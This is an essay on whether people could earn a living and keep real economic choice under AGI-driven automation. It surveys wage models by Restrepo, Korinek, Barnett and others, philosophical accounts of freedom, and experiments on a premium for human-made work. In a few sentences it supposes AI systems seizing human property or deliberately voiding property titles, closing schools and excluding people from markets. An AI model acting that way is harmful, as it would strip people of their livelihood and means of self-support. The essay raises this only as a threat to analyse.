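# Human livelihoods under widespread automation: whether people would keep enough to live on and real economic choice

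## Wages, subsistence and meaningful economic choice

Most adults support themselves by working for pay. Automation puts them in competition with machines that do the same work for less money. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every kind of paid work a human can, including physical work. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how ordinary people would live in an economy with AGI. Some expect that people could still earn a living by working. Others expect wages to fall below the cost of staying alive, and disagree about whether property and public support could make up the difference. Some writers also doubt that courts, schools and governments would keep serving people whose work nobody needs, and some fear that AI systems, or the people who control them, would take what humans own.

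The dispute concerns both whether people would have enough to live on and whether they would have any real say over how they live, since a person can have plenty to live on without having that say.

### Where a livelihood comes from

An income can come from work, ownership or transfers. Work brings wages or self-employment earnings. Ownership brings rent, interest and dividends, as well as the use of what one owns, such as a house. Transfers are payments that require no work in return, such as a disability benefit. These categories can overlap. Alaska, for example, pays every resident a yearly dividend from the state's oil revenues, which is a transfer drawn from public property. In *The Universal Basic Income* (2013), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wrote that this dividend had never been much above $2,000 a person.

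Most people of working age live mainly on what they earn from work. Few own enough to live on rent and dividends, and transfers also depend on work, since contributions from workers and employers largely fund social insurance. In *Basic income*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght describe the received wisdom of the twentieth century as the view that growth creates jobs, jobs give most households a decent income, and social insurance looks after the others. They doubt that this still works, because many countries have more joblessness and insecurity than in the 1960s although output per head has doubled or trebled. The strategy depends on a growing economy needing more workers. If output could grow without hiring, most households would lose their main income, and social insurance would also lose its contributors.

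### How a competitive market sets a wage

An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. In a hypothetical town, many identical bakeries each have one oven.

| Bakers at the oven | Loaves a day | Extra loaves from the last baker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 |

Each additional baker adds less output because the bakers share an oven. Suppose most ovens have three bakers and a few have only two. A third baker adds 20 loaves a day, so an owner with two bakers gains by hiring another at any wage below 20. These owners bid against each other until the wage reaches 20. Nobody pays more, because a third baker would then cost more than he adds. The bakers are interchangeable, so all of them earn 20.

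Suppose subsistence, the income a person needs to stay alive, is 12 loaves a day. At a wage of 20, the bakers live tolerably. If newcomers arrive until most ovens have four bakers and a few have three, the same bidding brings the wage down to 10, and a full day's work no longer keeps a baker alive. The owner compares what a worker adds with what a worker costs, and neither figure depends on how much the worker needs to eat. A legal minimum wage of 12 would not help the fourth baker, because in this simple market the owner would let him go.

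Machines can raise or lower wages. An oven that doubles every figure in the table also doubles the wage. But if owners can rent, for 5 loaves a day, a machine that does exactly what a baker does, no owner will pay a baker more than 5 loaves, however productive the bakery has become. In real labour markets, employers with few rivals can pay less than the marginal product, and unions can push pay up, but neither guarantees a minimum to what an employer gains by hiring.

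If wages have no floor, it may seem odd that for most of history they stayed near subsistence and did not sink far below it. The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, gives the usual explanation, which goes back to Thomas Malthus. He writes the output of the pre-industrial economy as

Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was scarce and people could multiply, so population grew until the marginal product of labour had dropped to subsistence. Beyond that point more people meant hunger and death. Births and deaths therefore held the wage where it was, and they did so by removing people.

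In the industrial economy capital, K, takes the place of land:

Y = A F(K, L)

Machines and buildings accumulated, technology improved, and the number of workers grew only slowly. Labour became the scarce input. Output in the advanced countries rose about 20-fold, and the marginal product of labour rose in parallel. For an economy with AGI, Korinek writes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines in the form of robots and compute, the computing capacity available to run AI. The plus sign does the work here. Each machine counts as one more worker, and factories can turn out machines much faster than families raise children. That is an assumption of the model and no finding: Korinek takes it as given that AGI arrives and that robots able to do any physical job follow soon after. If people keep some tasks that machines do badly or that customers want a human to do, the sum L + M is the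 wrong expression, and the wage need not follow the machine's cost.

Incomes have also fallen below subsistence in modern economies without automation. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) points out that many major modern famines happened while food was about as plentiful as before, and sometimes at its peak. Particular groups, such as landless labourers, pastoralists and fishermen, starved because what they had to sell no longer bought enough food. This could happen without anyone breaking property or contract law. The famines are evidence that plentiful food and a working legal order do not by themselves keep everyone alive, which matters for any argument that abundance alone would make everyone comfortable.

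### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo made an early statement that machines can harm workers in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1821. He wrote that he had long thought labour-saving machinery good for every class, apart from the trouble of moving between trades. He had expected workers discharged from one trade to find work in another, because the capital that had employed them still existed and its owner would want to use it. He now withdrew this opinion as far as it concerned labourers.

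His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is used to pay wages. Each year the workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000, which restores the wage fund and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of the workers to building a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine and a stock of food and necessaries, each worth £7,500. After he consumes his usual £2,000, £5,500 remains to pay wages, down from £13,000. The capitalist has lost nothing, since his profit (the net produce) is unchanged, but the gross produce from which the workers live has halved.

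The example depends on the idea that employers pay wages out of a stock of provisions saved beforehand, which was common at the time but which later economists abandoned. Ricardo himself qualified the result. He argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and in time hire more people, that inventions arrive gradually, and that a country that discouraged machinery would drive its capital abroad, leaving it to employ no one at home. His distinction between the owner's gain and the worker's still holds, since the first can rise while the second falls. He also argued that capital invested at home must always create some demand for labour, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", but this reassurance does not apply to AGI, which by definition could work without that assistance.

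### Surplus and the institutions that generate it

Wages are different from an economy's surplus, which is what it produces beyond what its producers need to survive and keep producing. In an invented example, a farming family harvests 1,000 kilos of grain a year, eats 900 and keeps 100 for seed. There is no surplus, so the farm can support only the people on it.

Suppose the family then gets a secure title to the land. Digging drains is hard work that brings benefits over ten years, so it becomes worth doing once the family can count on keeping the field that long. The harvest rises to 1,300 kilos. The family trades the extra 300 for a plough from a smith, who makes better ploughs than they could because he does nothing else, and later harvests reach 1,700. A daughter goes to school, learns to read and calculate, and plants by a printed guide instead of by habit. The farm now yields 2,000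 kilos. If the family still needs 1,000, the other 1,000 can feed, or at least help feed, a smith, a teacher and a judge to settle disputes about the title.

Property law, courts, markets, money, schools and public health are surplus-generating institutions because they let people specialise, trade and invest. They also cost money to run, which the surplus pays for. Much of the family's productivity therefore depends on institutions outside it. Without secure title to its field, the family would let the drains silt up, since someone else might take the land next spring. It would also have to make its own ploughs if there were no market where it could buy them.

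People do not necessarily share in a large surplus. If a farm's output doubled but the landlord could claim the extra 1,000 kilos as rent, the family would be no better off. Similarly, an economy run by machines could produce an enormous surplus while human wages were below subsistence. People's livelihoods would then depend on who owned the machines and how much the owners or the state passed on.

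### What counts as meaningful choice

People who live on what others give them may live well but still lack meaningful choice, so income is too narrow a standard. Meaningful choice, as used here, means having a livelihood that is above subsistence and that no one can take away at will, along with an acceptable alternative to it. Each requirement has a source in political philosophy.

The requirement that people have enough to live on comes mostly from Sen, though he would not measure it by wages. Sen (1985) writes in *The Standard of Living* that "you could be well off, without being well." He also rejects contentment as the measure, because a poor, ill and overworked person whom religion or propaganda has reconciled to his lot is not doing well merely because he is satisfied. Under Sen's capability approach, living standards depend on what people are able to do and be, such as whether they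 can be well nourished, escape avoidable illness and move about freely. An adequate income therefore differs from person to person, and someone with a costly illness needs more.

Some would object that poverty without coercion is no loss of freedom. The negative view of freedom, which Robert Nozick's theory of property rights exemplifies, holds that a person is free as long as others do not interfere. On this view, someone who goes hungry because wages are low has suffered no violation if nobody has stopped them from seeking better pay. The economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of words to say that someone who cannot afford something lacks freedom, because that person lacks power instead. Sen defends the wider use of the word but notes that the choice of word matters little as long as the missing thing gets the weight it deserves. That seems right for the present purpose, and readers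 who share Knight's objection can replace "choice" with "power" without changing the requirements.

The need for an alternative is less obvious. Standard consumer theory values a set of options by the best one in it. By that measure, a person who loses every option except the one she would have picked anyway is exactly as well off as before. Sen replies that how much freedom someone has is separate from which option she ends up with. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could have eaten.

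Van Parijs distinguishes formal freedom, which is only the right to do something, from real freedom, which also includes the means to do it. *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) summarizes his theory that a free society enforces a structure of rights, lets each person own herself, and gives each person the greatest possible opportunity to do whatever she might want to do, with priority to those who have the least opportunity. He therefore argues for a basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test and no duty to work. He says its purpose is to give people the power to say no to "a boss, a bureaucrat, or a spouse" and yes to badly paid work they like. In economic terms, a basic income improves a person's outside option, which is what she can fall back on if she refuses an offer.

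The conditions on a payment matter as well as its size. Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that a benefit tied to work can strengthen employers, who can pay less to people who would lose the benefit if they quit. They also argue that even a basic income too small to live on gives people more choice, because it lets them take a more attractive job at lower pay. This second argument assumes that there are other jobs to take. One Belgian proposal they cite would pay adults about €600 a month, and they note that such proposals often fall below the official poverty line. In an economy where nobody will pay for human work, that €600 would be a person's whole income, and it would not be enough to live on.

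The philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with security against withdrawal. His book *Republicanism* (1997) revived an idea of liberty from the republican tradition of thought about self-government (unrelated to the American party), which he calls freedom as non-domination. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave must watch his moods. The same worry applies to officials who hand out benefits. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty? (2025)* notes that the power of administrative bureaucracies has led some republican theorists to favour an unconditional payment.

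If an income had to be impossible to withdraw, no income would qualify, because employers can close and parliaments can cut pensions. The requirement therefore has to limit how much discretion others have to withdraw it. A pension that a legislature can reduce only by an open vote, which pensioners take part in and can then challenge in court, is more secure than an allowance that one official can stop alone. Security is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about how much is enough.

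Suppose a woman lives on a large private estate whose owner gives her a cottage, good food, a doctor and spending money, and has never been unkind to her. She has no savings, and nobody else for miles around would house or employ her. The owner can end the arrangement at any time without giving a reason, and she would have no claim against him. She lives far above subsistence but has no meaningful choice, because if she refused a request and he evicted her, she would have nowhere to go. A lease for life that a court would enforce would make her secure, but she would still have only one life open to her. If instead a neighbouring estate would take her in on equally revocable terms, she would have an alternative but would depend on somebody's goodwill in either place.

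Widespread automation could leave people with too little meaningful economic choice in several ways. Wages could fall below subsistence, as the fixed-factor argument predicts when machines multiply but an input such as land does not. People could live comfortably on payments from owners or the state but still be in the same position as the woman on the estate. Rentier states are a partial precedent, since their governments get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their people's work. People could also keep their incomes but find that AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Ricardo described a similar case, in which a farmer dismisses fifty of his hundred men because the food that kept them will keep horses that yield him more. Or AI systems, or the people who control them, could deliberately weaken people's capacity to produce by voiding property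 titles, closing schools or shutting people out of markets. In the other cases, people whom no employer wants may still be able to farm, build and trade among themselves, provided they keep some land and a court that will enforce their agreements. Deliberately weakening their capacity to produce would block that option too.

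## The view that human work would still earn a living

People could still have paid work even if AI did every job better than any person. Computing capacity used for one task cannot be used for another at the same time, so human work that frees some of that capacity is worth something to whoever owns it. Some economists conclude that people could still earn wages after AGI, and in one model average wages are at least as high as before. Another argument is that many buyers want a person to do the work, however good the machine is.

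### Trading with a better producer

Ricardo came to fear that machinery could hurt labourers, but he also gave the standard reason why a weaker producer can still find someone to trade with. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than the trading partner would give up. In an invented example, a robot and a human cook can each spend the day making meals or drafting contracts.

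| | Meals in a day | Or contracts in a day | Meals given up per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Cook | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The robot is better at both jobs, but drafting a contract takes the cook as long as making ten meals, and takes the robot only as long as making two. Suppose they trade at four meals per contract. The cook makes ten meals, swaps four for a contract and keeps six, whereas drafting the contract herself would have left her with no meals. The robot's owner gets four meals for one contract, and making those meals would have taken the robot as long as drafting two contracts. Both sides gain, and they would still gain if the robot were a thousand times better than the cook, as long as it was not better by the same factor at both jobs.

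A person can gain from trade and still earn too little to live on. The example compares the cook's position only with what she could make alone. If her family needs twelve meals a day, she falls short both before and after the trade. She also needs ingredients and a stove to make her ten meals. If robot owners bid up the price of both until she can afford to make only three, the principle still holds, but it guarantees only that trade will leave her no worse off than she would be with three meals a day.

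The example also assumes a fixed number of robots, but firms can build more. With enough of them, some robots cook while others draft contracts, and competition between their owners brings the price to two meals per contract, because a robot can cook two meals in the time it takes to draft one contract. The cook benefits, since her ten meals now buy five contracts. But her day's work is now worth a sixth of a robot's day, the time a robot would need to cook ten meals, and adding more robots doesn't change that.

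### Valuing people by the compute they save

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy on this idea. For each type of work, he writes the amount done as

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. If α is infinite, only people can do the work. Restrepo assumes that AGI makes α finite for every type of work, including physical work, for which Q also covers energy. He also assumes that total compute grows without limit, although at any moment there is only so much of it. AGI therefore makes it possible to automate everything, but some work may not be worth the compute.

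He then divides work by whether growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless more of that work gets done or its value rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. As examples he suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics. He says all these examples are only illustrative, since the boundary depends on what people will want in future.

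In the long run, compute does at least part of all bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might suggest that people should specialise in some jobs and AI in the rest. If only people grew food and compute did everything else, then as compute multiplied, other goods would become more plentiful and food would hold back growth. The price of food would rise until someone used compute to grow it. Such a split can therefore last only where the human part is supplementary. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage never required both sides to specialise fully. When one trading partner is much larger, it makes both goods and its own costs set the price, as in the example of the robots and the cook.

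Once compute does part of every bottleneck, an hour of human work matters for the compute it frees, which can move to any other task. Restrepo measures a skill in compute-equivalent units: the compute needed to replace a person in the most compute-intensive work that person can do. The cook saves a sixth of a robot-day by cooking and a thirtieth by drafting contracts, so she should cook, and her skill is worth a sixth of a robot-day. If all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

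Y = A(Q + H)

where H is the compute-equivalent of everyone's skills added together and A is the output from one unit of compute. Korinek wrote a similar plus sign straight into his production function. Restrepo assumes it only within each type of work and derives it for the economy as a whole, whatever way the types of work combined before AGI.

Under the formula, a person whose skill is worth 3 units of compute adds 3A to output and earns 3A, because an employer who had to pay more would use compute instead. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. Enough people do this work to keep wages below that level, and if wages rose above it, firms would automate the work.

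The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, falls for a simpler reason. In this example, A is 1, H is 100, and compute grows.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

In the model, nobody's wage falls, but nearly all the new income goes to the owners of compute, so the share paid to workers approaches zero. The model does not predict when this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and at least 10^16 for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains still have tens of thousands of times the capacity of all the computers. He also cites a long-run estimate for compute of 10^54, which would make human capacity negligible by comparison.

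In an extension of the model, compute also does scientific research, and the resulting level of technology multiplies the contributions of both compute and human work. Wages would then rise with technology even while the labour share went to zero.

### Why average wages would not fall in the model

The argument so far allows a person's compute-equivalent to be worth less than a day's food. Restrepo rules this out for the average worker by imagining a zone without AGI. Suppose 1,000 people with a typical mix of skills each earned 100 a day before AGI. If they moved into the zone and worked by the old methods, they would again produce 100,000 a day between them. If the average wage outside were only 80, the outside economy would lose 80,000 a day when they left, so anyone could profit by hiring them at 90 to work in the old way. Competition would raise the wage to at least 100 as long as somebody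 could set up such a zone, even if nobody did.

This is the strongest argument that people could live on their work after AGI, since average pay before AGI would be well above subsistence in most rich countries. But it concerns only the average, and some skills could still lose most of their value. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, whereas the zone would have to outbid AI-run firms for the land and energy that the old methods used. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case. He replies that AGI would also expand the supply of such inputs, and that even if it did not, the combined income of workers and landowners would still rise. He points out that people as a group own the land as well as their labour. But a tenant could still end up worse off, because their wage could fall while the landlord's rental income rose by more.

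The transition to this long-run economy could be gradual or abrupt, depending on whether compute or AI capability limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and AI capability is the limit, firms automate each type of work as soon as AI can do it, and wages can jump up or down. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn a large premium because the work still depends on them. When AI can do the last of those tasks, they lose this premium and their pay drops to the cost of the compute that could replace them. Employment data so far come from an economy in which people still have other tasks to move to, so they don't show what would happen to pay at this last step.

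### Objections to the model

Restrepo presented the paper at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In their response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider his conclusion about workers much less certain than he does. His comparison starts from an economy with no compute, and they doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers in the same way. They cite evidence from David Autor and Neil Thompson that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's own account of the transition gives a reason to take this doubt seriously, because some of today's pay may be a premium for work that AI cannot yet do, and his zone argument does not show that workers would keep that premium.

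They also object to the assumption that doubling labour and compute doubles output. A shortage of rare earth minerals could limit growth however much compute there is, so AI would have to find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for workers. The model treats production and consumption as one step, so the same assumption applies to what people want to buy. But as people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services such as healthcare, entertainment and education. This could help human workers if buyers want a person to provide those services. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI firms could gain enough political power to stop paying workers their marginal product, which is the basis of every wage in the model.

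The discussants' doubts about compute, by contrast, may favour workers, because people stay competitive if compute stays expensive. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. The discussants cite an analysis of computer vision which estimated that some human work would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating it halved every year. That analysis covers only one technology, and such a delay would not change the level wages eventually reach.

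In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin raise a problem that does not depend on land. People are productive partly because others invest in their training and build tools for them to use. If AI offers better returns, investors may stop paying for either. Restrepo's model leaves this out, since compute is the only capital in it. Fradkin also calls it ridiculous to argue that people could break away and recreate the old economy. Yet he still thinks wages will probably rise. In the conversation, he guesses that there is about an 80 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI, and Benzell guesses about 70 per cent.

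### When cheaper machines raise wages

An older line of reasoning reaches a similar conclusion without assuming AGI. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces it to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who studied an economy with a single good that people can either consume or use as capital. In a numerical version, a unit of output takes 0.5 hours of labour and 0.5 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, so each unit of capital costs 1.10. Competition leaves no profit, so costs must add up to the price of the good, which is 1:

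0.5 × wage + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1

The wage starts at 0.90. A new method then cuts the labour needed for each unit of output to 0.1 hours, a fifth of what it was, but uses 0.8 units of capital. If the interest rate stays at 10 per cent, the same calculation gives a wage of 1.20, a third higher than before, because firms expand and compete for workers. But if this investment makes capital scarce and drives the interest rate up to just over 14 per cent, the wage falls to about 0.86.

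Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, extend this to an economy with many goods and many kinds of workers. They find that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and they say the data support this condition. In their 2017 working paper, they also prove that at least one kind of worker must gain, and that all must gain if people can move freely between occupations. Without such movement, the winners might be a small group. In slides for a talk, *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, Manning argues that somebody must gain because better technology means more output. New machines earn only what they add to output, and the owners of old machines gain nothing unless machines become more expensive. The gain must therefore go to workers, because labour is the only input that investment cannot increase.

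The result depends on several conditions. The interest rate must stay constant, which in effect means savers supply as much capital as firms want at that rate. The economist Ben Moll says in a comment on the Digitopoly post that he, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo have overturned the result by relaxing this condition. Firms must also not use new technology to widen their mark-ups, the margins they add to their costs. Finally, doubling labour, capital and materials must double output, which it won't if the economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as land.

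One of Manning's examples shows how much damage a fixed factor can do:

Y = (L + θK)^α

Here K is the number of machines, θ is how many workers each machine replaces, and α (not Restrepo's α) is less than 1 because a factor in fixed supply limits output. Firms add machines until the last one just covers its cost, and the wage then equals the cost of a machine divided by θ. In the bakery town, a machine renting for 5 loaves a day held a baker's wage to 5. If an improved machine costs the same and replaces two bakers, the wage falls to 2.5. Total income rises, but the gain goes to the owner of the fixed factor. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett assumes a factor of this kind when he forecasts that wages could fall below subsistence. Caselli and Manning accept that such a factor is possible, for example if robots needed some rare earth, but point out that most warnings about technology do not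 rely on one.

AGI also undermines the result directly. The gains went to workers because labour was fixed, and it is no longer fixed if firms can build robots identical to people. Caselli and Manning say that in the long run both wages and prices would then fall to zero, in an economy of total abundance. What a wage can buy depends on the ratio of wages to prices, which is undefined when both are zero. They acknowledge that their method does not suit this case. *Robot Arithmetic* is therefore good evidence against the idea that better machines must make workers poorer, but weak evidence about AGI. Restrepo's model avoids the problem because compute always remains scarce enough to have a price.

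### Buyers who want a person

In all these models, an employer pays a person no more than it would cost to have a machine do the work. That cap doesn't apply if the buyer specifically wants a person to do it. The reasons people watch other people play football, for example, wouldn't apply to a match between machines. The economist Alex Imas expects, in *What will be scarce?*, that spending will move towards what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of what the customer buys. If the owners of compute always spent 5 per cent of their income on such services, the workers' total pay would grow as fast as the owners' income, and labour's share of income would not go to zero.

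Imas attributes part of this demand to people wanting things that others cannot have. Fortune (2026) reports that in an experiment he ran with Kristóf Madarász, people would pay about twice as much for the same good once they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not buy it. In follow-up work with Graelin Mandel, AI involvement sharply reduced this premium because people assumed that AI could always make more copies. This helps human workers only while buyers make that assumption, and a firm could weaken it by selling machine-made goods in strictly limited numbers.

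Most people say they favour human work when researchers ask them directly. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a human. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many experiments in which people rated the same painting or piece of music lower after learning that a machine had made it. The results are weaker when people have to spend their own money.

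Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. They told half the readers that AI had written it and let the others believe that a published author had. Halfway through the story, they asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how long they would work, to read the ending. Readers who thought the story was AI-written judged it clearly worse, but they offered practically the same amount of money and time. This was true even of the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing. Because readers made their offers after starting the story, the experiment does not show whether the AI label would have put them off starting it.

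Other experiments with payment had different results. In *Creative destruction* (2026), a market experiment with games, consumers would pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they did not know which was which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They’re Told It’s AI*, also found that listeners preferred the AI-made songs, but disclosure lowered what people would pay, mainly among pop listeners. AI products may do worse in actual markets. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports that AI-made products are flooding online marketplaces while customers choose human-made ones. Sales figures alone cannot show whether customers avoid these products because AI made them or because they are poor products.

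These studies mostly concern stories, songs, pictures and games, which people can buy without meeting the maker. They provide little evidence about nursing, teaching or live performance, where the case for a human premium is stronger. Restrepo argues that even in such work, enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI equal to a team of the world's best were available at any hour, and whether parents would refuse a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it. In his model, the human touch raises the amount of compute needed to replace a person, but that amount remains finite.

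That is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for sport, where human struggle is part of what spectators value. Thompson and colleagues therefore use athletes as their example of work that compute could not replace. Benzell's example is a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. An AI could perform every motion and still not be the right recipient. Fradkin replies that he can easily imagine a virtual priest, and Benzell answers that a human rabbi would decide whether it counted. Some human jobs may survive because rules limit who may do them, whatever machines can do.

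The number of people who could live on such work depends on how much of it buyers want. Fradkin observes that demand for live performances is limited, and if it stops growing, adding performers lowers the pay for each. Service workers can also buy from one another, but a barber and a musician who cut hair and play for each other still need food and somewhere to live. If they own neither land nor compute, they have to sell enough to people who do.

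## The view that wages would fall below the cost of living

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that human wages could fall below what a person needs to stay alive because land is limited. Firms can build more robots and computers but not more land, so each extra worker, human or machine, has less land to work with and adds less to output. Even workers who sell services depend on land, because they have to buy food, which takes land to grow. Barnett thinks wages will more likely than not fall below subsistence within a century.

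### Machines that multiply and land that does not

Barnett writes the economy's output as

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, or any other essential input that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Barnett justifies this by imagining a second, identical Earth, which would produce as much again. With land fixed, doubling only labour and capital less than doubles output. As in Korinek's formula for an economy with AGI, each AI worker adds to L just as a person would.

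The wage is the marginal product of labour, which here is a A L^(a−1) K^b W^c, where A is technology, L labour, K capital and W land. The values a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 are illustrative. With these values, if AI multiplies labour by 100 while capital and technology stay fixed, the wage falls to about 16 per cent of its old level. If labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold, each worker has as many tools as before but a thousandth of the land, and the wage halves unless A doubles. Output grows about 500-fold, and so does landowners' income, because they always collect a tenth of output.

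The fall to 16 per cent illustrates Barnett's short-run fear that firms might make AIs much faster than they could build the factories, roads and railways that make workers productive. The world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would take enormous planning and many slow permits. But AIs could also speed up construction and do research that raises A, so Barnett finds it plausible that wages would hold steady or rise for many years after AGI.

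He doubts that technology could keep this up for ever. Growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must slow as it nears physical limits. After that, AIs and capital could go on multiplying, but technology would no longer improve enough to make up for the shrinking amount of land and energy per worker.

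Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger stopped wages from settling below subsistence by reducing the number of workers. With AGI, fewer people would not mean fewer workers, since firms could build AIs in their place. Firms would keep adding AIs until the last one brought in only enough to cover its upkeep, which Barnett takes to be mainly energy, and a person doing the same work could earn no more than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts from food. If an equally capable AI ran on 10 watts, the wage could settle at a level that covered the AI's energy but was too low for a person to live on. Barnett adds that AI hardware would not have to be more efficient than a body, because an AI that never tires or loses concentration would get more done with the same energy.

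In the Epoch AI article, Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He did not calculate these figures from the formula, and he allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and early mistrust of AI in management and government. The land argument gives little support to the 20-year figure, because he thinks technology is still far from its limits. That figure depends mainly on a shortage of capital in the short run, when he also expects new technology to push wages up. His forecast covers only wages, and he is broadly optimistic that people would live comfortably on investments, state support and charity, though he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

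How quickly land scarcity lowers wages depends heavily on c. If the wage starts at ten times subsistence and technology stands still, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to bring it down to subsistence when c is 0.1, but only about 2,000-fold when c is 0.3. The formula keeps the landowners' share of income constant. If producers found it hard to economise on land as it became scarce, that share would rise and wages would fall sooner.

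### The race between automation and capital

Wages could also collapse without any fixed input. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures takes almost no compute, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, although people find it easy. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those up to a certain complexity, which rises as technology improves. The economy needs all the tasks and cannot easily replace one with another.

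Automating a task lets plentiful machines take over from scarce people, which raises output and pulls wages up. But it also sends the displaced people into the remaining human tasks, where each newcomer adds less. Labour stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. In words, there must be more capital for each automated task than labour for each task that still needs a person. Past this threshold, the human-only tasks can't absorb everybody. Some people go back to working alongside machines on tasks that either can do, where they earn only what a unit of capital earns. Workers can move freely between tasks in the basic model, so even those doing work that no machine can do earn no more.

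In one of Korinek and Suh's examples there are ten units of capital for each worker, and the tasks are strong complements. Their formula then gives these values, with output and the wage both equal to 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

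The wage falls by about 85 per cent from its peak even though machines still cannot do 9 per cent of the tasks. Before the fall, wages rise more than sixfold, so anyone judging by past wages would have little warning of it.

The example keeps capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to saving. If some tasks will always be too complex for machines, wages can rise indefinitely, provided automation is slow enough for capital to keep up. With the parameters from Korinek and Suh's simulations, the speed limit is about 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks automated each year, and below about 9 per cent, faster automation makes wages grow faster. But if human tasks have some maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse however much people save.

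Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
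| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail stays human | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while the wage stays flat. The simulations' figures of 5 and 20 years come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so they are assumptions rather than evidence about when AGI will arrive.

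Korinek and Suh's model does not include a subsistence level, so a wage collapse in it does not necessarily mean that wages fall below subsistence. With their parameters, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a little over a third of its starting level. An average worker in a rich country could probably survive on a third of today's pay, but many low-paid workers would be in serious trouble.

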